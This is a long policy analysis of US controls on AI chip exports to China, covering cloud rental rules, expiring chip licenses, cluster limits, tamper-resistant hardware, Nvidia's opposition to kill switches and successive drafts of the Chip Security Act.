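A provisioning audit does not reveal that a customer is a front. If a Singaporean shell company rents the 1,500 GPUs for a developer in Shenzhen and pays its bills, the provider's records will match the meter readings and the racks, so the provider's identity check has to catch this. Investigators could still learn from the audit that a company with no known product is using two megawatts of computing. If BIS collected the results from several providers, it could also spot a customer that had divided its demand among them.

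### Security, privacy and the host countries

BIS argues for limiting remote access because a company can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. The dangers it lists are better weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage and disinformation. If Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips together supply almost half of China's AI computing power, controlling only physical shipments leaves a very large gap. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

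A reasonable argument against restricting rentals is that a provider can cut off a customer who rents a chip in Malaysia, and a government can put pressure on the provider, but neither has that control over a chip smuggled into Shenzhen. If Chinese companies can no longer rent, some of them will buy from smugglers instead, and black market prices will rise. BIS can soften this effect by approving rentals that seem harmless, on condition that the provider accepts audits. It is hard to predict whether BIS will do this, because case-by-case review can be lenient or close to a ban.

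Every large customer gives up some privacy, including the great majority with no connection to China. Each must disclose details of its owners, and an auditor may learn how much computing it uses, which can reveal its plans to competitors if the information leaks. Ownership checks can also conflict with foreign law. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm writing about a separate BIS rule on the affiliates of listed companies, warns that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit collecting the ownership data that BIS wants. It also found that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership stakes across the different government lists. The remote-access rule depends on headquarters and parent companies, so the problems won't be identical, but a provider in Frankfurt could well face both sets of demands.

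These burdens seem acceptable if BIS keeps to the threshold and auditors collect only identities and quantities. Inspecting what customers compute, or requiring full ownership records from someone renting a single GPU, would be much harder to justify.

Cloud companies in the five countries that BIS singled out have more reason to complain. A Malaysian provider now generally needs a license to buy advanced chips, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not, as long as the exporter reports the sale. This may be a sensible way to reduce diversion, since American companies are easier to punish, but it also gives them a commercial advantage unrelated to how carefully they check their customers. Bresnick and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than half of the cloud market.

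BIS says it may also penalize countries whose governments tolerate evasion, through import restrictions, further license requirements or a downgrade of their export status, and may put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. This should encourage Malaysia and Thailand to police their data centers, but could also persuade them that depending on American chips is risky.

Host countries may also doubt that their treatment depends on their own conduct. According to Freifeld, Commerce justified the UAE's promotion partly by its help against Iran and its investments in the United States, neither of which concerns who rents G42's chips. Politics in Washington also matters. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, which it announced days after the treasury secretary had criticized Commerce for being slow to restrict exports to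 Megaspeed. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a clash with China.

BIS could make the system fairer, and probably more effective, by tying exemptions to verified behavior instead of nationality. A Malaysian operator that identifies its large customers, accepts provisioning audits and lets inspectors in could get the same exemption that American companies now have. The risk of losing that exemption would give it a reason not to rent to a front company, and BIS would learn more about the operator's tenants than it knows about G42's.

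## Restricting or disabling a chip after sale

Attestation, timed pings and inspections produce reports, and someone then has to decide how to respond. If a chip fails a location check, BIS can question its owner or refuse the next export license, but the chip keeps running. Enforcement built into the hardware would stop the chip or limit what it can do.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a tradeoff in building rules into chips. The rules prevent violations directly, so nobody has to catch and punish the violator, but whoever sets them gains great power over other people's chips with little effort. Mistakes also do more harm than under a system that only reports violations, because a false shutdown deprives an honest operator of its hardware, while a false report only requires it to explain itself.

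The main designs differ most in what happens when an owner keeps the chip offline:

| Design | How it works | If the owner keeps the chip offline |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up authorization | The chip does no work until it receives a signed approval | It can't work after its next restart, unless someone brings it an approval |
| Expiring operating license | The chip works until it has used up an allowance | It stops when its stored licenses run out |
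| Cluster limit | The chip can exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others | The limit stays in force |
| Remote stop command | The chip shuts down when it receives a signal | It keeps running |

A remote stop command is nearly useless against smugglers because they can block the signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to disable a chip remotely is to refuse to renew an expiring license.

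### How an expiring license works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that could run on existing chips. The owner sends a regulator the chip's identification number. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing that number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under a week.

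When the chip starts, it completes secure boot and then looks for an unused license in its memory. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the license is for this chip, and makes sure that the license number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, adds the license's allowance to a meter and begins work.

The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip checks for another license, and an operator who has stored several in advance will hardly notice the change. If there isn't one, the chip stops computing and displays an error message saying that a license is needed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also allows a milder version, in which the chip continues at reduced capacity.

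The chip needs a tamper-resistant record of used licenses, because otherwise an owner could restore an old copy of its memory and reuse the same license forever. Petrie suggests burning fuses to record them, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license took one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licenses and 25 years with quarterly ones. Longer licenses are also easier for operators, but they let a diverted chip run for longer before it stops.

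A license identifies a chip but not its location, so a front company in Malaysia could request licenses for chips in Shenzhen and email them there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes refusing renewal when a chip moves to a prohibited country, but the regulator would need other evidence of the move, such as a failed location ping or inspection.

Even so, licensing would fix the main weakness of location checks, which is that a smuggled chip can keep working without responding to them. A licensed chip would stop working unless someone kept applying to renew its license, and the regulator could demand a timed ping or a visit with each application.

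### When the network or the issuer fails

A network outage does little harm at first, because the chip checks its license locally. The operator can fetch the next license over another connection or bring it in on a memory stick. Data centers that stay offline for security could do the same. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also suggests a data diode, a device that lets licenses in but no data out.

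A power cut is more serious because, in Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it switches off and needs a fresh license to restart. A data center with 10,000 GPUs and one spare license for each could recover from one power cut, but after a second power cut it would need 10,000 new licenses to resume full operation.

If the license issuer fails, operators can use only the licenses they have already stored. Suppose licenses last 90 days, their expiry dates are evenly spread, and nobody has spares. After a nine-day outage, a tenth of all chips would have stopped. A large training run could stop on the first day, because its chips run in sync and one missing chip can hold up the rest.

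With one spare 90-day license for each chip, the same outage would not stop any chips, as long as the power stayed on. But a smuggler with a spare license could use a diverted chip for up to 180 days. A reserve for honest operators gives smugglers the same grace period unless regulators treat customers differently. For example, an established cloud provider might get a year's licenses in advance and a new reseller only a month's. To stop owners from stockpiling licenses, Petrie would have each chip attest that it had used its old ones before the regulator issued more.

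Another safeguard is to let unlicensed chips keep doing some harmless work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose license has lapsed could still run in a small cluster, or run programs that authorities had approved. This would limit both the damage from an outage and the issuer's power over owners. But owners could refuse to update these permanent permissions, so a loophole in them might stay open for good.

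### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting

Representative Foster's May 2025 plan included a start-up check and would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) noted that a start-up check would be more complex than verifying location. Foster said it was time to ask chip makers how they would implement it. The bill he intends to introduce in 2027 would require a license check before a GPU can connect.

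Petrie describes one form of start-up check in which the chip creates a request containing a random number, the owner passes it to the regulator, and the chip begins work only when it receives a signed license for that request. An old license won't work, so the chip doesn't need a secure record of past ones. But the owner can't store spare licenses, because nobody knows the next random number in advance. Every restart would therefore depend on the regulator being available.

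A start-up check is well timed to catch smugglers, because they have to switch a server off to move it and would trigger the check when they switched it back on. It would also cover a chip that no landmark server had ever pinged because it went straight from a port to Shenzhen. As with an expiring license, a front company could forward the request, so the regulator would still want to time the chip's replies before approving the request.

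Neither design affects chips already in use unless their owners install new firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of easier export approval or of the warranty, and using attestation to confirm that the chip can no longer load the old version. Honest companies might accept this, but smugglers would not, so hundreds of thousands of chips already in China would probably keep working as before.

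### Limits on linking chips together

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A cluster limit would slow data exchange between a fixed group of chips and anything outside it, without slowing the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else.

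The slow connection would be enough to run a finished model, because text takes up little space. If each of the 128 chips produced 1,000 words or word fragments a second at four bytes each, the group would send about half a megabyte a second. Training involves sending far more data, because groups that train a 70-billion-parameter model together have to share updates to all its parameters, or about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a connection of 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take almost four hours, and a training run normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

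Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often. According to the same report, progress in such distributed training could let several smaller sites share one large training run. A cluster limit would also not stop a smuggler's customers from running finished models on small groups of chips.

According to the report, the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology. But it relies on physical access and monitoring, which a data center in Shenzhen would not allow. To work on smuggled chips, the limit would have to be built into the hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a built-in limit whose settings the exporter could update as training methods change.

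Petrie and Aarne explain how encryption could restrict which chips work together. The operator lists the chips it plans to connect, and a security processor beside each chip asks an outside authority to approve the list. Each processor then sends its encryption key only to the approved chips, so any other chip receives data it can't read. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3 percent of its computing power.

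### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An owner with the right equipment can attack all of these designs physically. For instance, a well-timed change in voltage can make some chips accept firmware with an invalid signature. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposal to protect the rules as well as the chip. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the main studies.

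A FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the chip and the outside world. It can monitor the data and instructions going in and out, sign reports about them, and block work that breaks a rule. A rule might require the chip to have a current license or be near a trusted landmark, or it might bar the chip from joining a training run above a certain size. An owner could also use the device only for reporting.

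The enclosure surrounds both processors. In one design, a fine electrical mesh runs through its walls. Drilling or cutting into them changes the mesh's resistance, which triggers the enclosure to erase the secret keys. It can also be designed to destroy the chip, with a surge of voltage or by changing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

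The rules can be updated, and the device could require several parties to sign a change before accepting it. To keep owners from ignoring updates, it could block the chip unless they installed one every three months or so. This amounts to an expiring license, and it would cause the same problems if the update service failed.

A FlexHEG can't detect how someone will use a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches software for security flaws, which looks the same whether its user wants to fix or exploit them. The device also can't detect who ultimately benefits from the work, so it would not expose a front company that follows all the technical rules.

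### What exists and what is still a proposal

Much of the groundwork is already in shipped chips, but the parts that would resist a determined owner are not.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware, rollback protection and attestation | In shipped chips, including the H100 |
| Small general-purpose processors inside the GPU | In shipped chips; Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 in each GPU |
| License-checking firmware | Proposed; Petrie estimated six months to develop a robust version |
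| Hardware-enforced cluster limit | Proposed; could build on existing network cards |
| Guarantee processor | Proposed; open-source security chips offer a starting point |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | On sale for small encryption devices; proposed for AI chips |

Petrie thought in 2024 that license-checking firmware could reach new and existing chips within a year, though he didn't have access to their design details. He thinks the change is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some GPUs in 2021. CNAS notes that some chip companies already offer licenses that let them deactivate certain features remotely. Nvidia would still have to write and sign the firmware for its own chips.

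FlexHEGs would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne expect deployment to take two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate. If chip makers have to build the parts into new designs, Petrie and Aarne expect that work to take one to four years, and the new chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. Together, these stages add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work.

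The longer estimate seems safer for export control, because the enclosure is the least developed part and matters most against smugglers. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through a barrier meant to keep tools out. Technicians also need to repair servers, but a secure enclosure should ideally never be opened. Petrie and Aarne think that national governments can probably defeat even the best enclosures now available. Still, an attack that takes an expert laboratory several days per chip would be a serious obstacle to a dealer with 1,000 chips.

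### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia opposes any function that would let others disable its chips after sale. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because attackers would need to defeat only one control to shut down hardware used in hospitals, air traffic systems and scientific research. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

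Reber cites the Clipper Chip as a historical example. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with it, and its existence undermined users' trust. He rejects comparisons with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

Supporters of location checks reply that a location report the owner can see is neither a backdoor nor a way to turn the chip off. CNAS argues that well-designed security hardware needs no secret monitoring. It contrasts the Clipper Chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects users' data and helps deter theft by blocking unauthorized software.

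This is a good answer for location reporting, but not for licensing. Reber himself endorses monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. But CNAS lists operating licenses alongside location checks as promising tools, and a license that a chip needs for all its work is effectively a kill switch. The Apple comparison is also limited, because a phone's security chip mostly protects its owner, while an export license would be enforced against the owner.

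In Congress, the Chip Security Act also links the two functions. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) describes it as combining location verification with an assessment of ways to stop unauthorized use. The assessment would not itself disable any chips, but it gives Nvidia some reason to see location checks as a first step toward disabling them.

By late 2026, "kill switch" was also being used in Washington to mean a way to stop an AI system that is causing harm. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) discusses proposals for doing this. A data center operator could stop such a system by disconnecting its own chips, which would need no special function inside them. This approach can't be relied on for smuggled chips, because the person who controls their power supply is the one breaking the rules.

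### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025, soon after the US government lifted its restriction on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. According to TechInformed, these included possible tracking and remote shutdown. The agency demanded documentation, as CPO Magazine reports in *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips contain anything that would give outsiders remote access or control, and Reber's article repeated the denial.

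Nvidia's denial is credible, since a hidden shutdown function would endanger its business worldwide if anyone found it. But buyers can't confirm the denial by examining the chip, because its design is secret. American lawmakers had also been publicly discussing tracking and start-up controls for months, which made the accusation easier to believe. Because the Chinese government has an interest in steering buyers toward Chinese chips, its inquiry is weak evidence of a backdoor, though it does suggest how easily the suspicion can spread.

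If each H20 had needed a monthly license to keep running, the US restriction of April 2025 could have disabled chips that Chinese customers had already bought lawfully. Even buyers who obeyed every rule would have had good reason to fear such a requirement. Buyers in Malaysia or the UAE could reasonably worry that a future restriction would disable their chips too.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one side restrict the other's chips. They suggest that rival countries review the design together and justify each choice, or that each side supply its own security processor. Joint review could reveal such a flaw, but it would not reassure a buyer who fears that the US government will openly refuse to renew licenses.

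### Which objections apply to which function

| Objection | Location reporting | Disabling |
|---|---|---|
| An attack could stop many chips at once | No | Yes |
| An outage could stop honest owners' work | No, but it could cause false alarms | Yes |
| A government could use it to put pressure on other countries | Only indirectly | Yes |
| New code could contain security flaws | Yes | Yes |
| It could reveal customers' data | Not by design | Not by design |
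| Foreign buyers may distrust the chips | Yes | Yes, with more reason |

Nvidia's warning about a single point of attack applies most strongly to a remote stop command, because anyone who stole the right key could send one. It applies less to expiring licenses, because a thief with the regulator's key could issue licenses to smugglers but could not cancel the ones honest owners had stored. To stop those owners' chips, an attacker would have to keep the issuer offline until the licenses ran out, or get the owners to install harmful firmware. The firmware risk already exists, because Nvidia's firmware key is valuable to attackers today.

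Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three. A thief would then need two keys to forge a license, and the system would keep working if one regulator failed. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery harder still, but any one regulator could then halt renewals.

Neither a timed reply nor a license file needs customer data, so the comparison with Clipper is weak on privacy. It is more persuasive as a warning about flawed security hardware that owners can't remove. That warning also applies to compulsory reporting, but a bug in a reporting function would do less damage if the function couldn't stop the chip.

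Location reporting seems justified now, provided that owners can see it and outsiders can examine the code. Disabling should wait until independent testers have attacked a prototype and a trial has shown what happens when the issuer goes offline. The best place to start would be new chips sold to buyers who could not otherwise get an export license, because they could weigh the risk of a shutdown against having no chips at all.

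## Whether technical measures can replace export licenses

If BIS approved a sale only because it could locate the chips or shut them down, the technology would be replacing part of what a license does. For many buyers, technical checks could also make it safe for BIS to stop requiring an application for each sale while keeping the rule that chips may not go to China without permission. They can't replace that rule, because a location check exposes a violation only if a law or contract limits where the chip may be.

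### What a license does

A license application names the buyer, the destination and the intended use, so officials can refuse a sale before the chips ship. The application also matters after delivery. The original Chip Security Act of May 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have required license holders to report any credible information that a chip was not at the location, or not with the user, named in the application.

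BIS can approve a sale it would otherwise refuse by attaching conditions to the license. For example, it might require the operator to admit inspectors and to turn away tenants with Chinese parent companies. A company that breaks a condition risks fines or prosecution, and BIS can suspend or revoke its license. Revocation stops future shipments but doesn't disable chips that have already arrived.

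The table compares these functions with what each technical measure can do.

| Function of a license | Vetting | Attestation | Location checks | Inspections | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before export | Informs the decision | No | No | Can confirm that the site is real | No |
| Name the user and use | Identifies the buyer, but not the real use | No | No | Can find some undeclared tenants | Can cap the size of a job, but not its purpose |
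| Impose conditions | Only through a contract | Checks identity and firmware | Check the country | Check most physical conditions | Enforce technical conditions |
| Create liability | Can show what the seller knew | Shows which chip replied | Give a lead | Give direct evidence | No |
| Allow revocation | Can stop the next sale | No | No | No | Could stop a delivered chip |

None of the technical measures can settle whether a sale should happen. Even after a seller vets a buyer thoroughly, policy questions remain, such as how much computing power the UAE should have. A chip maker is badly placed to answer such questions for the government, especially since it earns money only if the sale goes ahead.

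Liability also depends on a legal rule. Suppose location checks show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to somewhere near Bangkok. If its license requires it to stay in a particular building in Malaysia, the owner has violated the license. Without such a condition, the owner may have moved it lawfully.

Operating limits could stop a chip from working after delivery, which a license can't do, but for AI chips these limits are still only proposals.

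An export license records where a chip is supposed to be, but BIS needs location checks or inspections to learn whether it is there.

### One sale of 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company near Kuala Lumpur orders 10,000 Blackwell chips. They cost about $450 million, based on the price of roughly $45,000 per chip implied by Megaspeed's reported imports. The company secretly plans to send 1,000 of them to China and rent another 2,000 to a Chinese developer through a shell company in Singapore.

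With licensing alone, the seller applies to BIS, which looks into the buyer's owners, building and customers. BIS may discover the plan and refuse. Otherwise, it might approve the sale on condition that the chips stay in the named building and that the company rents none to Chinese developers. After delivery, BIS knows little more than what the company reports. If officers visit once a year and the company moves the 1,000 chips out the day after a visit, they could be gone for almost a year before anyone counts them. Once an officer finds the empty racks, the case is fairly simple because the license names the building where the chips must stay.

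With technical measures alone, nobody applies to the government for an export license. The seller vets the buyer, and the chips provide attestations and respond to timed pings, which reveal a move to China within days. If one customer has 10,000 chips and 1,000 are diverted, a system that flags 80 percent of diverted chips and 2 percent of the others produces 800 correct flags and 180 false ones, which is an alarming result.

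But the seller alone would have decided whether to trust a buyer offering $450 million. Unless a contract or regulation required the buyer to explain the flags, it could ignore them. The seller could refuse further orders, but that would matter little to a buyer that already had everything it wanted. The 2,000 rented chips would pass every test because they never left the building.

With both attestation and location checks, BIS could approve the purchase in stages. The first 2,000 chips would ship, and the next 2,000 would follow only after the first batch had attested and pings had placed it in the right area. A company that diverted chips from the first batch would lose access to the other 8,000. A smuggler would wait for the last delivery before moving the chips, but the pings would still show the move. An inspector who then requested attestations from 29 randomly chosen chips would have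 a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

The license also makes the technical evidence easier to use. If it requires every chip to keep reporting, the company violates the license as soon as 1,000 chips stop reporting without an explanation, and BIS doesn't have to prove that they reached Shenzhen.

If a little-known Singaporean company rented 2,000 GPUs, a provisioning audit would show the rental, but BIS would still have to find out who was behind the company.

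Combining export licenses with location checks costs little compared with the hardware. A large landmark network might cost $12.50 per chip a year, so pinging 10,000 chips would cost $125,000 a year. Waiting for a license can cost far more. If the chips have a useful life of five years, each month they sit idle wastes about $7.5 million of their value, or 60 times the yearly cost of the pings. A legitimate buyer would therefore have good reason to accept location checks in return for a quicker decision.

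### Faster approval in return for checks

The Chip Security Act has linked chip security to looser export controls from the start. The May 2025 bill states that security mechanisms may allow more flexible export controls, with "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partner countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision dated July 15, 2025, suggested faster license processing for chips with enhanced security. Neither text guaranteed these incentives, and Commerce would only have had to consider them.

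A certification scheme could give exporters the right to ship chips to a data center without a license for each order. BIS would certify the data center and the security features of the chips it uses. An operator that bought 10,000 chips in ten orders would then need one approval instead of ten. The certificate would lapse if chips stopped responding without explanation, or if the operator turned inspectors away or hid a large tenant.

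Technical checks would replace repeated license applications, but BIS would still decide once, in advance, whom to trust. The Data Center Validated End User program already works in much the same way, but relies on logs and twice-yearly reports written by the operator. Daily signed replies from the chips would be much better evidence than these records that the chips are still in the data center.

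Officials could treat a location check as proof of more than it shows. In a hypothetical case, 1 million chips are exported under ordinary licensing, smugglers divert 3 percent of them to China, and Chinese developers secretly rent another 5 percent, which gives China the use of 80,000 chips. Location checks then cut smuggling to 1 percent, which encourages officials to approve exports of 2 million chips. Smuggled chips fall from 30,000 to 20,000, but rented chips rise from 50,000 to 100,000, so China has the use of 120,000.

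Wider approval can therefore backfire even if the location checks work perfectly. Wider approval makes sense only if the operator also has to identify its large tenants and accept audits of them. Quicker approval is easier to defend, because a buyer that BIS would have approved anyway gets the same chips a few months earlier.

### From a 180-day deadline to an assessment

Many of the Act's supporters care more about stopping smugglers than about faster approval. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar said the Act would make it harder to steal from the United States. On this view, technical checks are a duty on top of licensing, and none of the Act's published versions would abolish a license requirement.

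The Act has changed a good deal since Representatives Huizenga and Foster introduced it. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, 2026, differs from both of the 2025 texts:

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step for Commerce | Require location verification | Require location verification | Assess the options and report to Congress |
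| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Methods listed | None | Audits, company certifications, timed pings, others | Audits, company attestations, timed pings, others |
| What the mechanism must verify | Location | Location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

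The May 2025 deadline was very ambitious, since only the shortest published estimate, from IAPS, suggests that a timed-ping system could be ready in six months. The bill also required Commerce to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function, which could have included disabling them. By contrast, the July draft stated that the Act did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration. The unanimous vote suggests that smuggling worries both parties, but the bill was also easier to support because by then Commerce could comply without requiring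 any new technology.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes parts of the committee's March version, which the June amendment changed in two further ways. Under the March version, Commerce had to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but under the June amendment it must do so only as far as its own recommendations to Congress support. The March version also called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks to BIS, while under the June amendment the rule "may include" one. Both changes give Commerce more discretion, so a reluctant secretary could produce a much weaker system than a determined one.

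Another change, to the reporting duty, limits how far the Act could replace licensing. The May 2025 bill would have required license holders to report a chip that had reached the wrong user. The possible reporting duty in the June amendment covers only chips that may have been diverted to a country of concern or that someone has tampered with. It would not apply if a Malaysian company handed its servers to an unapproved Malaysian tenant, so the license or the remote-access rule would have to cover that case.

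### What the June 2026 amendment would require

Most of the duties in the June amendment fall on the Secretary of Commerce. On the day the Act became law, the secretary would start an assessment of possible security mechanisms, their costs and incentives for companies to adopt them. If that day were December 31, 2026, the later steps would fall on these dates:

| Deadline after enactment | Example date | Duty of the Commerce Department |
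|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 29, 2027 | Report its recommendations to Congress |
| 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Propose regulations |
| One year | December 31, 2027 | Issue the final rule and require a security mechanism |
| Two years | December 31, 2028 | Report on possible improvements, then again each year for three years |

The final rule would cover AI data center chips, and computers containing them, that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Each chip or computer would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether it has illegally gone to a country of concern. Those are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. The rule would not cover chips in the United States, or chips already abroad unless someone re-exported or transferred them.

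The security requirement in the June terms covers more exports than licensing does, because it applies to exports to any foreign country. G42, for example, can currently receive chips without a license, but those chips would still need a security mechanism. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might ask more of a new reseller in Thailand than of Microsoft in Germany.

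The June amendment does not settle who would have to comply. It would have Commerce seek comments on who should be subject to the rule, and it exempts companies that only fabricate chips. The exemption would not cover Nvidia, which designs its chips, but the Taiwanese factory that makes them would have no duty to install anything. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal from an advocacy group that supports the Act, describes the Act simply as a requirement for advanced chip manufacturers.

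Commerce could accept any of several mechanisms:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular attestations from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed pings through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern.

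The second option is stricter than a buyer's promise on an end-user certificate. A US-headquartered company would have to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips and supervises their repair and disposal. That could suit Amazon or Google, which run their own data centers, but not a server builder that has sold its machines. The condition about control mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is less clear whether it covers other organizations that Commerce considers reliable. The final rule should close that gap, because otherwise a foreign operator might qualify on its reputation alone.

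The amendment would also let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a registry of each chip's location and current end user. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Inspectors need this registry, but the amendment would not require Commerce to create it. Rehman thinks it should, and that seems right.

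A violation would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's licensing rules. The technical checks would therefore get their legal force from the export control system they are sometimes meant to replace.

Finally, under the June amendment, Commerce would tell Congress whether controls on particular countries could be loosened for chips with security mechanisms. This provision introduces conditional substitution only as a recommendation, so an exporter that installed every mechanism Commerce asked for could still need a license for each sale.

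### Objections from industry and from supporters

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Act in March as untested and potentially infeasible, although Nvidia privately disagreed, according to Foster. The June amendment answers much of this objection. Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and it could require only techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law. The Act would not direct it to mandate a location system that needs physical changes to the chip. Inspections are an accepted mechanism and BIS already carries them out, so the claim that nobody could comply is hard to defend. The main open question is how much compliance would cost for chips spread over hundreds of sites.

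Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would first have to find that the requirements were inconsistent with national security and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver provision responds directly to the fear that buyers will turn to Huawei, but its conditions are strict enough that Nvidia could not count on a waiver.

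The association's complaint that the technology is untested is still partly valid, because the amendment calls for consultation with companies and experts but not for a field trial. Commerce would have 210 days to make its recommendations. That is enough time to ping a few thousand chips in Malaysia and Vietnam, and Commerce should do so before it decides on a rule. CSET proposed letting companies try different methods before BIS mandates any, and the amendment's list of options would allow that.

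Commerce would have to study whether stronger mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat them at scale. That study is due two years after enactment, a year after the first mechanisms would become compulsory. Commerce would have to consult cybersecurity experts during the first assessment, so it could examine the same questions then, and there is no good reason to wait.

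Nvidia might also find the amendment's clause on kill switches less reassuring than it first appears. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), but it doesn't forbid them, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. An explicit ban would reassure foreign buyers more, but it would also rule out the expiring licenses that could disable a smuggled chip.

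Some supporters of chip tracking have the opposite complaint. Rehman, who writes as a concerned reader with no legal experience, objects that the inspections are only "periodic", so a company could hide violations before the auditors arrived. Commerce could still require surprise visits under that wording, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long, since stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. Huizenga has acknowledged industry feedback without saying which changes it produced.

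A one-year deadline seems reasonable for a first system based on inspections and firmware. It matches Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for timed pings, and Commerce could act sooner. The four-year wait is harder to justify for data center hardware because companies may replace it in about that time.

### The defense bill of December 8, 2026

Huizenga submitted the June amendment for the House's version of the annual defense bill, but that does not mean the House adopted it. The House passed its version of the bill on July 22. Negotiators from both chambers then worked out a common text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8. The House version of that text is Rogers's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

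The negotiated bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) does not name the Act but reports that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the bill's MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. They could also have changed the tracking requirements, including the June deadlines and exemptions, so the June amendment shows how the Chip Security Act was meant to work but may not match what companies will have to do.

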